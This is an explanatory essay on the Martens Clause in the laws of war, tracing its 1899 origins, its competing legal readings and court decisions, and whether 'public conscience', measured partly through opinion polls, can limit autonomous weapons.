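# The Martens Clause and AI: public conscience as a legal limit on autonomous weapons and other AI systems

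## The Martens Clause and the law it belongs to

The Martens Clause is a provision in the laws of war that keeps people protected by established custom, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience when no treaty rule covers them. It is named after Friedrich (in Russian, Fyodor) Martens, the jurist and diplomat who read out the first version as a Russian delegate to the Hague Peace Conference of 1899. Later treaties repeat it. Opponents of autonomous weapons now rely on it to argue that the law already forbids some of these weapons, although no treaty names them. Whether that argument works depends on what the clause means and on the law around it.

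### How humanitarian law works

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, limits how the parties to an armed conflict may fight and protects the people caught up in it. It applies equally to both sides, whoever started the war; a separate body of law governs the decision to go to war. It binds states and, in civil wars, organised armed groups, and individuals can be tried as war criminals for serious breaches. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a neutral body in Geneva founded in 1863, promotes and interprets this law. Governments take its interpretations seriously but are not bound by them.

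The law comes mainly from treaties and custom. A treaty binds only the states that join it. Practically every state has joined the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which protect wounded soldiers, shipwrecked sailors, prisoners of war and civilians in enemy hands. Additional Protocol I of 1977 contains the detailed rules on attacks in wars between states. Fewer states have joined it, and the United States and Israel are among those that have not.

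Customary international law is unwritten. It forms when states generally behave in a certain way because they believe the law requires it, a belief lawyers call *opinio juris*. If a navy leaves enemy hospital ships alone, its restraint counts towards a rule when its government considers such attacks illegal, but not when the navy is merely short of torpedoes. Custom binds even states that have signed no treaty, except those that objected persistently while the rule was forming. It is weakest on new technology, because there is little state practice for a weapon that armies have hardly used.

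Four rules do most of the work when an army attacks, and they hold as custom as well as treaty law:

- Distinction: attackers must tell combatants and military objectives apart from civilians and civilian objects, and may aim only at the military ones.
- Proportionality: they may not launch an attack if they expect the incidental harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage.
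- Precaution: they must take constant care to spare civilians, which includes checking the target, choosing means that reduce the harm, and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.
- Unnecessary suffering: they may not use weapons whose nature is to injure combatants beyond what the military purpose needs.

These rules are compromises between military necessity and humanity. Staiano (2025), in *Principles of Humanity*, traces Article 35 of Additional Protocol I, which limits the warring parties' choice of weapons, to a general principle that the two must be balanced.

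### The wording, and what changed

The 1899 clause, as printed in *War on Land* in the United States treaty series, begins "Until a more complete code of the laws of war is issued". The states then declare that, in cases their regulations don't cover, people "remain under the protection and empire of the principles of international law", and they list the sources of those principles. The main versions compare as follows.

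| | Hague Convention II, 1899 | Hague Convention IV, 1907 | Additional Protocol I, 1977 | Additional Protocol II, 1977 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place in the treaty | Preamble | Preamble | Article 1(2) | Preamble |
| Gap | Cases outside the annexed regulations | Cases outside the annexed regulations | Cases outside the Protocol and other agreements | Cases outside "the law in force" |
| People protected | "populations and belligerents" | "the inhabitants and the belligerents" | "civilians and combatants" | "the human person" |
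| Custom | "usages established between civilized nations" | "usages established among civilized peoples" | "established custom" | No mention |
| Humanity | "laws of humanity" | "laws of humanity" | "principles of humanity" | "principles of humanity" |
| Conscience | "requirements of the public conscience" | "dictates of the public conscience" | "dictates of public conscience" | "dictates of the public conscience" |

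The change to the Martens Clause between 1899 and 1907 was in the English translation. *The origins, causes and enduring significance of the Martens Clause* (2022), an admiring account of Martens by the Russian scholar Ivanenko, notes that the 1907 conference kept the clause intact. The French phrase, which *Clause Martens* reproduces from the 1899 text, is "exigences de la conscience publique". English translations render "exigences" as "requirements" in the 1899 text and "dictates" in the 1907 text. The official American print of the *Convention Respecting the Laws and Customs of War on Land* (1907) sets the French original beside an English translation. So an argument about the 1907 text that relies on the commanding sense of "dictates" relies on a translator's word choice. This is not true of Protocol I, whose English text is authentic.

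The 1977 changes were more substantial. As Ivanenko points out, the drafters dropped the phrase about civilised nations and moved the clause from the preamble into the body of the treaty. A preamble sets out purposes and guides the reading of the articles, but it does not normally create duties by itself, so the move strengthened the clause's legal status. The drafters also left out a sentence, found in both Hague versions, declaring that the clause applies "especially" to Articles 1 and 2 of the regulations, which define who counts as a lawful fighter. The wording of Protocol I therefore no longer ties the clause to that subject.

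Additional Protocol II, which covers civil wars, has a shorter version of the clause that omits custom. In 1977 there was little settled custom to invoke, since treaty rules for civil wars went back only to 1949. The omission is a problem for the narrowest of the three readings that lawyers defend, which is that the clause merely recalls that custom still applies.

The Geneva Conventions of 1949 contain the clause, although some popular accounts say they don't. It is easy to miss because the drafters put it near the end, among the articles on denunciation (a state's formal withdrawal from a treaty). Minai, in *The Belgian Martens Clause* (2023), quotes the passage, which is the same in Article 63 of the First Convention, Article 62 of the Second, Article 142 of the Third and Article 158 of the Fourth. A state that withdraws remains bound by the obligations that flow from the principles of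 the law of nations, which the text derives from usages, the laws of humanity and the dictates of the public conscience. At The Hague in 1899, the clause had a different purpose, which was to cover cases that the treaty had missed.

The Martens Clause also appears in the preamble to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty with separate protocols on particular kinds of arms. The wording is almost identical to that of Protocol I. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have all joined the CCW. States that joined it but never accepted Protocol I have therefore still agreed to a treaty containing the clause, though only in its preamble. The ICRC goes further in its casebook and treats the clause as customary law, which would make it binding on every state.

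### The quarrel at The Hague

The delegates of 1899 worked from a declaration drafted at a conference in Brussels in 1874, which no state had ratified. Two of its articles defined who counted as a belligerent, and therefore who would be held as a prisoner of war if captured instead of punished as a criminal. Militias and volunteer corps qualified if they had a responsible commander, wore a recognisable emblem, carried their arms openly and respected the laws of war. So did inhabitants who spontaneously took up arms as an invader approached. Neither article covered people who rose up after the enemy had occupied their territory.

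That omission was deliberate. The Belgian government explained the background to its parliament in the memorandum that opens the Chambre des Représentants' *Projet de loi approuvant l'Acte final de la Conférence de la Paix* (1900). At Brussels, Russia's first draft denied belligerent status to people who rose up under occupation, its second granted that status on conditions, and a German draft denied it again. The delegates dropped all three drafts during the debate and left the matter to unwritten law.

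The same dispute returned in 1899. *The Martens Clause and Military Necessity* (Hayashi, 2008) describes it as a dispute between small states that could expect to be occupied and Germany and Russia. According to *The Modern Relevance of the Martens Clause* (Crawford, 2006), the large military powers wanted to treat resistance fighters as *francs-tireurs*, irregulars whom a captor could execute. Auguste Beernaert, the Belgian delegate, argued that a small country needs every means of defence, and that a treaty telling citizens to stand aside would weaken their patriotism. He preferred to leave the question to the law of nations. Martens, who chaired the subcommission, objected at first. According to the minutes that Minai quotes, he warned that uncertainty on these points would let the interests of force triumph over those of humanity.

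Later in June Martens read out his declaration. The conference, he explained, had not managed to agree on rules for every case, but it did not intend to leave the remaining cases to "the arbitrary judgment of the military commanders". The clause followed, and then a sentence that applied it especially to the two articles on belligerents. Beernaert accepted at once and asked the conference to put the declaration into its final act. (Ivanenko gives the Belgian part to Édouard Descamps, who was also a delegate, but the minutes and the memorandum both name Beernaert.)

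The Belgian government admitted to parliament that it had to either accept the compromise or refuse a convention full of useful rules. It still thought the result better than the Brussels outcome, because populations now had the protection of the laws of humanity and of public conscience as well as the usages of war. Beernaert had told the conference that no country or general would dare to break the laws of universal conscience, since the offender would become an outcast among civilised nations. But no delegate had obtained a right that captured resistance fighters could plead before a military court. They gained one fifty years later, in 1949, when the Third Geneva Convention gave prisoner-of-war status to members of organised resistance movements that meet the listed conditions, including movements in occupied territory.

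### A humanitarian clause or a diplomatic device

Ivanenko describes the clause's origin as a humanitarian triumph, in which Martens had one night to rescue the convention and found words that every delegation could welcome. Rotem Giladi reads the same events in nearly the opposite way in *The Enactment of Irony* (*European Journal of International Law*, 2014). He argues that the makers of the clause used words to express the opposite of their literal meaning, and that the clause later came to stand for the opposite of its first use. In Minai's summary, Giladi agrees with the Italian jurist Antonio Cassese, who argued in 2000 that Martens wanted a way out of a deadlock and had no humanitarian purpose. The great powers kept the rules they wanted, and the small states got the clause instead of the right they had asked for.

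Considerable evidence supports this view. Martens had argued for firm rules in the name of humanity, then invoked humanity again to propose a text that left the hardest question open. Ivanenko himself reports that Martens ignored the clause in his scholarly writings, even in the 1905 edition of his treatise on international law. It would be odd for Martens to ignore the clause if he believed it had created a new source of law.

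Minai disagrees. He sorted the subcommission's minutes into 1,721 coded passages and found 30 that stressed humanity and 31 on military necessity. He then compared the stances of 25 states on resistance under occupation with five measures of national power, such as military personnel and steel production, and found no correlation above 0.38. He concludes that no deadlock between great and small powers could have existed.

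The statistics are not enough to support that conclusion. Minai codes 17 of the 25 states as neutral, and a few determined governments can block a conference that wants unanimity. The Belgian memorandum also describes just the kind of take-it-or-leave-it bargain that he rules out. References to humanity in debates about requisitions or the wounded don't explain why this particular text came about. His coding does show that the camps were mixed, since Britain sided with Belgium, and the Netherlands sided with Germany and Russia.

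His better evidence is a document that the historian Karma Nabulsi found in the archives of the Belgian foreign ministry. It indicates that Martens took his declaration from a draft preamble by a Belgian diplomat. If that is right, the words came from the small states' own side, and those states meant something by them rather than simply accepting a phrase that a great power had invented to quiet them. Giladi and Cassese could still be right about why Martens adopted the text and why Germany could accept it.

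Governments put the Martens Clause into treaties again in 1949, 1977 and 1980, long after the 1899 dispute over resistance in occupied territory, and they widened its reach each time they loosened its tie to that subject. Minai therefore separates the modern clause from the 1899 one and holds that its meaning does not follow from the 1899 debates. That seems correct. It means that critics can't dismiss the present clause as a trick of 1899, and that those who want to use it against new weapons can't appeal to the founders' intentions. They need the later texts, the court decisions and the practice of states.

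### From occupied populations to autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and strikes targets without further human intervention. One example is the Harpy, an Israeli munition already in service. Its crew launches it towards an area, where it circles for hours and searches for radar signals. When it detects a signal that matches its stored list, it dives into the radar and explodes. People choose the area, the time and the type of target, but nobody chooses the particular radar. Anti-personnel autonomous weapons, which are designed or used to strike people, draw the strongest moral objections. Decision-support systems instead propose targets, and a person formally decides on each attack, although Staiano warns that the person's review can shrink to almost nothing.

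No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Parties to Protocol I must examine the legality of any new weapon they acquire, and the four rules on attacks bind whoever launches one. States have discussed further rules within the CCW since 2014 and were still negotiating in 2026. The CCW works by consensus, so a single government can hold up a new protocol for years. The clause therefore attracts people who want limits now, because it was written for cases that treaties do not yet cover and does not depend on reluctant states signing a new treaty.

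Still, the clause fits autonomous weapons imperfectly. Martens's declaration dealt with people who took up arms against an occupier, and he did not want their fate left to the arbitrary judgment of commanders. Critics of autonomous weapons object that no commander makes a judgment at all at the moment of the strike. It is unclear whether a clause written about occupied populations can limit such weapons.

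## What legal force the clause has

Few lawyers deny that the Martens Clause is law today, but they disagree about what it requires. According to Distefano and Henry's *Final Provisions, Including the Martens Clause*, the only generally accepted interpretation is that the clause reminds states of their customary obligations. Under that interpretation, the clause can't ban a new weapon unless custom already forbids it, so the legal case against autonomous weapons depends on how much more the clause does.

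### Three readings

On the narrow reading, the clause only confirms that customary law still binds states after they have written a treaty. A court that finds a gap in the treaty looks for a customary rule, and if it finds none, the conduct is lawful. Christopher Greenwood, a British lawyer who later became a judge of the International Court of Justice, takes roughly this position. *The Martens Clause and the Laws of Armed Conflict* (Ticehurst, 1997) reports that he objects to wider readings because public conscience is too vague to support a separate rule of law. He accepts, though, that the clause may help persuade states to negotiate a ban.

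On the middle reading, the clause also governs how courts interpret other rules. Where a rule is vague or has two plausible meanings, the court must choose the meaning that fits humanity and public conscience. This requires an existing rule, from treaty or custom. Theodor Meron, who presided over the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, took this view in *The Martens Clause, Principles of Humanity, and Dictates of Public Conscience* (2000) and *The Humanization of International Law* (2006). Antonio Cassese, the tribunal's first president, shared it and added his own proposal about custom.

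On the broad reading, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience are independent legal standards, so conduct that violates them is unlawful even if no treaty or custom forbids it. Judge Mohamed Shahabuddeen of Guyana defended this view most fully in a 1996 dissent, and Ticehurst sympathises with it.

Ticehurst divides the readings a little differently. His intermediate reading is that conduct is not automatically lawful just because no treaty prohibits it. This is closer to the narrow reading than it seems, because the British government accepted it in its written argument to the International Court of Justice on nuclear weapons while still defending the narrow reading. Britain argued that if no treaty covers an act, one must look at custom. The disagreement is over acts that custom does not cover either. Britain called it axiomatic that the state may then act, but Germany's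 1992 military manual, which Meron quotes, states that an act that neither treaty nor custom expressly prohibits is not necessarily permissible.

Paulina Rob, in *Study 2.0 Featuring the Martens Clause* (Articles of War, 2025), calls the German position a reverse *Lotus* principle. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice declined to presume restrictions on the independence of states. Rob points out that reversing that rule still doesn't tell a court what should fill the gap.

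To see how the readings differ, suppose an army develops a device that permanently deafens enemy soldiers with sound. No treaty names it and no army has used it, so there is no custom specific to it.

- Narrow reading: a government lawyer checks the device against the general rules, above all the ban on unnecessary suffering. If the army can aim it, and can show that deafness brings a military advantage that a milder injury would not, the device is lawful.
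- Middle reading: the lawyer applies the same rules but has to notice that the ban on unnecessary suffering contains no measure for lifelong disability. That is a doubt about the rule's meaning, and the clause requires the lawyer to resolve it in favour of the victims. The device is probably unlawful.
- Broad reading: the device may be unlawful even if it clearly satisfies every existing rule, provided that the public conscience condemns it.

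The narrow and middle readings differ only where an existing rule is unclear, and the middle and broad readings differ where the existing rules are clear and the weapon complies with them. Most of the argument over any particular weapon is therefore about whether the existing rules leave a real doubt.

### Cassese's proposal about custom

In his 2000 article *The Martens Clause: Half a Loaf or Simply Pie in the Sky?*, Cassese rejected the broad reading but argued that the clause does more than guide interpretation. A customary rule normally requires general state practice and *opinio juris*. Cassese argued that the clause lowers the amount of practice needed for a humanitarian rule when *opinio juris* is strong. On this view, both elements are still required, and a court can't substitute its own moral convictions for the legal beliefs of states, but it need not wait for decades of consistent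 conduct on the battlefield.

There are decent reasons for the proposal. Courts have trouble proving practice in war. *When state practice does not exist* (2021), as *When state practice does not exist* (2021)

 puts it in its title, criminal tribunals from Nuremberg to Rwanda have had great difficulty in establishing what custom requires. Yet they depended on custom, because nobody may be punished under a rule that did not exist at the time.

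In its 1995 *Tadić* decision, the Yugoslavia tribunal explained more fully why it preferred official statements, military manuals and court decisions as evidence. Armies seldom let independent observers near their operations, and they withhold information or spread falsehoods about how they fight. Cryer (2012), in *International Criminal Tribunals and the Sources of International Law*, attributes the relevant passages to Cassese. Cryer also sees a political advantage in this method, since a government can hardly complain when a court holds it to its own declared position.

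Protocol I lists "established custom" beside humanity and conscience, but nothing in the clause's wording indicates that humanity and conscience reduce the proof that custom requires. Cassese's argument that they do therefore has to rely on how states and courts have used the clause since 1899. Meron, more modestly, observes that international institutions already tend to base humanitarian custom mainly on *opinio juris*, and he thinks the clause reinforces that tendency.

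### Krupp and the Nuremberg trials

In 1948 an American military tribunal at Nuremberg tried Alfried Krupp and eleven colleagues from the Krupp steel and arms company, and convicted Krupp of plundering property in occupied countries and using forced labour. The tribunal called the 1907 preamble, which contains the clause, "much more than a pious declaration". It described custom, the laws of humanity and the dictates of public conscience as "the legal yardstick" for cases that the specific provisions do not cover.

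This is probably the strongest statement of the broad reading in any majority judgment. But the judges did not need it to convict Krupp of plunder, since the Hague Regulations already protected private property in occupied territory. They also noted that the clause referred specifically to occupied territory, the setting of the case.

According to Meron, the clause was mainly used at Nuremberg for a different purpose, to answer defendants who complained that the judges were applying criminal law retroactively. It helped the tribunals argue that the prohibitions were older than the trials. In *Altstötter* (1947), the trial of officials from the Nazi justice system, the tribunal held that deporting people from occupied territory was already a crime under customary law, and cited the clause as additional authority. The Hague Regulations have no article on deportation, so here the clause helped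 to cover a gap, although the conviction rested on customary law.

### The Nuclear Weapons opinion of 1996

In 1994 the United Nations General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance. The Court answered with an advisory opinion, which doesn't bind states but carries great authority. No treaty then imposed a worldwide ban on nuclear weapons, so the case was the closest any international court has come to testing the clause on a weapon that no rule prohibits by name.

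Russia, whose delegate had introduced the clause in 1899, argued that it had become redundant. The original text applies "until a more complete code of the laws of war" exists, and in Russia's view states had completed that code in 1949 and 1977. Crawford sets out a similar argument, that the clause was only a stop-gap. The argument is weak because the treaties that supposedly completed the code repeat the clause, and the Protocol I version has no "until". Nauru made much the same point in its statement on the health organisation's question, saying that the clause "was not an historical aberration" because modern conventions had kept it alive.

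The United Kingdom argued that the clause could not by itself make nuclear weapons illegal, and that opponents had to point to a prohibition in customary law. The United States agreed and added that the clause cannot turn public opinion into custom. It also argued that no custom on nuclear weapons could form over the objection of the nuclear states, whose interests were most affected. Ticehurst objects that this lets the states that own a weapon veto its prohibition, and gives the strongest military powers the most influence over the law meant to restrain them.

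Several other governments asked the Court to go further. The Solomon Islands argued that general principles of humanity could create prohibitions without each state's consent. Australia said that even if nuclear weapons had once been compatible with humanity and public conscience, that did not settle whether they still were. It offered environmental and other treaties as cumulative evidence that they no longer were. Nauru proposed a wider range of evidence, including draft rules and declarations by qualified people outside government, such as a 1989 declaration by an international association of lawyers against nuclear arms.

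The Court mentioned the clause in three places without explaining it. In paragraph 78 it called the clause "an effective means of addressing the rapid evolution of military technology". In paragraph 84 it treated the clause as part of the customary law that existed before Protocol I, which means it binds states outside the Protocol too. In paragraph 87 it said the clause's continuing existence and applicability were beyond doubt, and relied on it to affirm that humanitarian law applies to nuclear weapons. A government therefore can't argue that the old rules don't apply to a weapon because it was invented after them. But a defender of the narrow reading can accept all three paragraphs.

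The Court based its conclusions on the principle of distinction and the ban on unnecessary suffering. It found the use of nuclear weapons "scarcely reconcilable" with respect for the law, but did not conclude that every use would necessarily break it. The judges split seven to seven on the final question, and President Mohammed Bedjaoui decided it with his casting vote. The Court concluded that using nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful, but that it could not say definitively whether their use would be lawful or unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake.

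The tie is a poor measure of support for the broad reading, because the seven judges who voted against that answer did so for opposite reasons. Shahabuddeen, Christopher Weeramantry of Sri Lanka and Abdul Koroma of Sierra Leone thought nuclear weapons were always unlawful. Others, such as the American judge Stephen Schwebel, thought the answer went too far in restricting them. A better measure is the vote on whether treaty or custom contained a comprehensive and universal prohibition of nuclear weapons as such. Eleven judges found none, and only Shahabuddeen, Weeramantry and Koroma dissented.

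The opinion also bears on Cassese's proposal, which he published four years later. The judges saw a growing belief among states that nuclear weapons should be illegal, but they found that the continuing practice of deterrence by states that had them prevented a customary ban. This doesn't refute Cassese, who was writing about sparse or inconsistent practice, not firmly contrary practice. It does suggest that his proposal would work best before powerful armies have come to depend on a weapon.

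### The dissenters' case for the broad reading

Shahabuddeen argued mainly from the clause's status. If the Court was right that the clause is itself a customary rule, then it must set some norm of conduct, and a mere reminder of rules that exist elsewhere sets none. He also argued from the text, which lists custom, humanity and conscience. Established custom is enough to prove a customary rule, so the references to humanity and conscience would be redundant if all three had to be present. Protocol II supports this second argument because its version of the clause omits custom.

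He also argued from history, inferring from Belgium's acceptance of the declaration in 1899 that its delegate believed the clause provided the missing protection. The Belgian government's memorandum to parliament only partly supports this, because it describes a forced compromise.

A rule can have legal force without prescribing conduct, which answers the argument from status. Lawyers distinguish primary norms, which prescribe conduct, from secondary norms, which govern how to identify, interpret or change other rules. Rob argues that every serious reading of the Martens Clause makes it a secondary norm. A duty to interpret unclear rules humanely is a legal duty, so Shahabuddeen's objection defeats the narrow reading without establishing the broad one. The textual argument doesn't establish the broad reading either, because the references to humanity and conscience still have an effect if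 they guide interpretation. Meron adds that the Protocol I wording is muddled, because it derives principles of international law from established custom, which is already international law.

Shahabuddeen rejected Nauru's open-ended list of evidence of the public conscience and relied only on authoritative sources, chiefly General Assembly resolutions. One of these, from 1983, condemned nuclear war as contrary to human conscience and reason. The Assembly had not adopted such resolutions unanimously, and they fell short of the ordinary test for proving custom. Shahabuddeen required them only to show the state of the public conscience, which is a lower standard, so resolutions that failed to establish a customary rule could still make a weapon unlawful.

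Koroma called the majority's search for specific prohibitions futile and attributed it to "an extreme form of positivism", the theory that law consists only of rules that states have consented to. Weeramantry wrote that the law also includes general principles beyond its express prohibitions. Ticehurst develops this thought into a defence of the clause as a link between positive law and natural law, the older idea that some moral rules bind everyone regardless of consent. Critics usually complain that each side claims natural law for itself. Ticehurst answers that the dictates of public conscience supply an objective test. This answer depends heavily on someone being able to establish reliably what those dictates are.

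Opponents can cite the Court's own 1966 judgment in the *South West Africa* cases, where the judges said that a court of law can consider moral principles only when they have sufficient expression in legal form. The natural reply is that the clause is such an expression, since states wrote humanity and conscience into binding treaties. This reply works for Article 1(2) of Protocol I, but it doesn't show whether the states that adopted the article meant to let judges create prohibitions from it.

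Most of the evidence on that point is against the broad reading. In 1919 the American members of the commission on responsibility for the First World War objected to prosecuting people for breaches of the laws of humanity, arguing that these laws had no fixed content. In 1920 Baron Descamps, who had been at The Hague in 1899, tried and failed to have the clause included among the sources of law for the new Permanent Court. Distefano and Henry report apparent agreement that the clause adds no new formal source of international law, meaning no new way of making binding rules. One exception is the German jurist Christian Tomuschat, who told the UN's International Law Commission in 1994 that general international law had a second source in the conscience of mankind.

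### Reprisals before the Yugoslavia tribunal

The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia dealt with the clause in cases about reprisals. A reprisal is an act that would normally break the laws of war, committed to make the other side stop its own violations. Protocol I forbids reprisals against civilians. Some states never fully accepted that ban, so it matters whether customary law also contains it.

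In May 1995, after a Croatian offensive, forces under Milan Martić, the leader of the Serb separatists in Croatia, fired rockets with cluster warheads into Zagreb and killed at least seven people. Martić was still at large in March 1996, so the judges used a procedure for reviewing the evidence in his absence. They attributed several rules, including the bans on attacking civilians and on reprisals against them, to elementary considerations of humanity and to the Martens Clause. In their view, humanity and the clause were the foundation of all humanitarian law and applied in every kind of armed conflict.

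The judges noted that no formal provision prohibited cluster bombs as such, and they did not use the clause to create one. Instead, they treated the choice of an inaccurate weapon against a city as evidence that the attackers meant to hit civilians. The hearing confirmed the indictment and led to an arrest warrant, but it was not a conviction, and no one argued Martić's side.

The clearest judicial version of the middle reading is in *Kupreškić* (2000), a case about the April 1993 attack on Ahmići, a village in central Bosnia where Bosnian Croat forces killed more than a hundred Muslim civilians. Cassese presided over the trial. The judges wrote that international practice contradicts the idea that humanity and public conscience are independent sources of law, but that courts must refer to them whenever a humanitarian rule is "not sufficiently rigorous or precise".

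The judges gave the example of an army that carries out a series of attacks on military targets, each of which harms civilians and falls in the grey area between lawful and unlawful. Each attack may satisfy the proportionality rule on its own, but the judges thought that the cumulative effect on civilians might still make the attacks unlawful once a court reads the rule in the light of the clause. The middle reading allows this use of the clause, but only because the proportionality rule does not state clearly whether to count attacks singly or together.

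The judges went further on reprisals and applied Cassese's proposal. They held that principles of humanitarian law may emerge under the pressure of humanity or public conscience "even where State practice is scant or inconsistent", and on that basis found that customary law now prohibits reprisals against civilians. Cryer observes that this gave judicial approval to views Cassese had already expressed as a scholar.

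Cryer also finds an error in the reasoning. Cassese's judgment relied on *opinio necessitatis*, a sense of social or moral need, instead of *opinio juris*, although Cassese himself had distinguished the two in 1999. Someone can think a rule necessary because the law lacks it. If a felt need counts as legal belief, judges can rely on a need that few governments have acknowledged as law, and the proposal loses the safeguard that made it different from the broad reading. Cryer's criticism seems right on this point, but it does not undermine the original proposal in cases where governments do say that the law already forbids something.

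States and other judges did not follow the ruling on reprisals. The British military manual of 2004 expressly rejected it. In Martić's own case in 2008, the tribunal's appeal judges upheld the finding that the attacks on Zagreb did not meet the conditions for a lawful reprisal. As Cryer notes, there would be no point in checking those conditions if such a reprisal could never be lawful, so the appeal judges probably accepted that some could be. By contrast, Cassese had grounded *Tadić* more carefully in state practice, and by 1998 negotiators drafting the statute of the International Criminal Court were citing it as an authority.

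The finding about custom was not essential to *Kupreškić* either. Croatia and Bosnia had both joined Protocol I before the massacre, as the tribunal noted, so the treaty ban on reprisals applied anyway.

### Whether the clause alone has ever been enough

No court appears to have outlawed a weapon or condemned conduct based on the clause alone. Krupp had broken the Hague Regulations, and the *Martić* judges could apply rules on attacking civilians. The International Court of Justice could have relied on the clause alone in 1996, when governments urged it to act, but it decided the matter on other rules.

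In *Shimoda* (1963), the Tokyo District Court held that the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had violated international law, though it denied the survivors compensation. Ticehurst records that the plaintiffs had argued from the spirit of the law, in case the positive rules contained no prohibition. The court didn't need that argument because it relied on existing rules about bombarding undefended cities and on the principle against unnecessary suffering. It condemned those two attacks without ruling that every use of a nuclear weapon is illegal.

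In the 1949 *Corfu Channel* judgment, the International Court of Justice also came close to applying the clause. Mines in Albanian waters had damaged two British warships and killed more than forty sailors. The treaty on mines applied only in wartime, so the court based Albania's duty to warn shipping on general principles, starting with "elementary considerations of humanity". Meron treats these considerations as identical to the clause's principles of humanity. But the judges did not cite the clause, and they also relied on freedom of navigation and each state's duty not to let its territory be used to harm other states.

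This record counts against the broad reading, but less than it might seem, because courts rarely get the chance to rule on a weapon. The International Court of Justice needs the consent of the states in a dispute or a request from a UN body, and criminal tribunals try individuals for acts that ordinary rules usually cover. The 1996 opinion is stronger evidence than the general silence, because the judges addressed the question directly and eleven of them found no general prohibition. Anyone who challenges a weapon in court will therefore probably need more than the clause, such as an unclear rule that the clause could help interpret or a body of *opinio juris* that it could strengthen.

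Defenders of the clause can reply that it may change a result without being sufficient on its own. In *Altstötter*, for example, the written regulations did not mention deportation, and the clause helped the judges show that this omission did not make deportation lawful. The defendants might still have been convicted without the clause, since the judges also cited older American practice, including an 1898 order for the occupation of Santiago de Cuba.

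The *Nicaragua* judgment of 1986 offers better evidence. Nicaragua had sued the United States over its support for the Contra rebels. An American reservation kept the International Court of Justice from applying certain multilateral treaties, and the judges did not decide whether these included the Geneva Conventions. Instead, they quoted the version of the clause in the Conventions' articles on withdrawal (denunciation), which keeps the underlying principles binding without the treaty. They judged the United States by those general principles and found that it had encouraged violations by producing a manual on psychological operations for the rebels. The clause helped them reach the merits without relying on the Conventions, but the Conventions already spelled out those principles.

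Meron writes that the clause "does not allow one to build castles of sand", and that humanity and conscience cannot by themselves make a weapon unlawful, "except in extreme cases". He would prefer opponents of a weapon to rely on distinction, proportionality and unnecessary suffering. Tomuschat similarly suggested in 1999 that moral principles may become positive law in situations of extreme gravity if existing law has no means of dealing with them. Neither gives a test for what is extreme. A government or campaign that relies on the exception would have to convince a court that public conscience condemns the weapon with unusual force.

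## What public conscience is and how it could be proved

To convince a court that the public conscience condemns a weapon, a government or campaign first has to explain what the public conscience is. None of the treaties that contain the Martens Clause defines it. Shahabuddeen looked for evidence of it in General Assembly resolutions, and Nauru cited a much longer list of documents. Opponents of autonomous weapons have often cited opinion polls. The phrase has several possible meanings, and whether any of this is good evidence depends on which one is used.

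### Four possible meanings

The public conscience could be majority opinion. A practice would then offend it if most people object, and the evidence would be a survey. The survey would have to cover the whole world, since the clause is part of a law that binds every state. This meaning is hard to accept because a majority could approve of something terrible. Charli Carpenter, an American political scientist, discusses torture in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), a post on an academic blog. Pollsters had asked Americans whether they would accept torture if it could stop a bomb from going off. The scenario persuaded some people, but a majority still opposed torture throughout George W. Bush's presidency.

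If the majority had favoured torture, torture would still have been illegal, because treaties forbid it without exception. But if no treaty had covered it, that majority would have left victims without the protection of public conscience, if the phrase is understood this way.

Public conscience could also be the considered moral judgement of informed people. The evidence would be reasoned statements by scientists, soldiers, lawyers or clergy, and their reasons would matter as much as their conclusions. Someone who opposes a weapon because it costs too much, for example, is not reporting a moral judgement. The philosopher Peter Asaro takes a similar view. According to *Of Killer Robots and Dictates of Public Conscience* (de Carvalho, 2020), he holds that public conscience includes a feeling of duty, so opinion research can help to clarify it but can't replace it. This approach is hard to apply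 to a weapon the public has never heard of, because the informed people are then mostly those who design the weapon or plan to use it, and they have an interest in a favourable judgement.

The declared views of governments would be the easiest evidence for lawyers to use, because votes, resolutions and diplomatic statements are on record. But governments and their citizens can disagree. Human Rights Watch's *Heed the Call* (2018) reports that in a 2017 Ipsos poll, opposition to autonomous weapons was strongest in Russia, at 69%, although De Carvalho lists Russia's government among those that opposed any prohibition. In China, 47% of respondents favoured using the weapons, yet China appears in a 2019 list of states calling for a prohibition. Meron proposes consulting both governments and the public, since either may hold immoral views.

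Finally, the phrase could refer to a moral truth that public opinion tracks imperfectly. Moral argument would then be the main evidence, and a poll would be indirect evidence at best. In 1899 a British delegate at The Hague defended expanding bullets as necessary against "savages" in colonial wars, and much of the European public would probably have agreed with him. If conscience is a moral truth, such wars violated it whatever Europeans thought. But a government can always deny that a moral claim is true, and courts have no agreed way to settle the dispute. In the nuclear weapons case, Australia suggested a partial remedy: letting international human rights standards shape what the public conscience requires. Weeramantry accepted this, but it replaces moral truth with texts that governments have already approved.

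The wording seems to favour considered judgement that is widely shared, because "conscience" suggests more than mere preference, and it would be strange to call a truth "public" if only a few people may have grasped it. Surveys still matter on this reading, since a claim by experts that something is a dictate of the public conscience would be hard to sustain if most people rejected it.

### What the early polls asked

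Carpenter ran the first well-known survey in May 2013, for her academic research on how campaigns create new norms. YouGov, a polling company, questioned 1,000 Americans matched to the population on traits such as age, race, education and party. *US Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons* (Carpenter, 2013) gives the exact wording. People read that a human controls today's drones but that several nations were developing robotic weapons that could make targeting and firing decisions independently. YouGov then asked how they felt about "the trend toward using completely autonomous" weapons in war, which some versions called "lethal robots" and others "robotic weapons".

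Overall, 55% were opposed, 39% strongly. On a second question, about a campaign for a treaty requiring human involvement in every decision to take a human life, 53% were supportive, 19% were opposed and 28% were unsure. Human Rights Watch adds that 73% of active-duty military personnel in the survey opposed the weapons, although they must have been a small group in a sample of 1,000.

Ipsos later asked the same question in three survey waves. Its *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) reproduces the question, which first explains that the United Nations was reviewing the strategic, legal and moral implications of weapons "capable of independently selecting targets and attacking those targets without human intervention". It then contrasts these weapons with drones and asks how people feel about the use of autonomous weapons in war. Human Rights Watch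 commissioned the second and third waves for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition it co-founded that seeks a ban. The figures for 2018 come from Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries* (2019).

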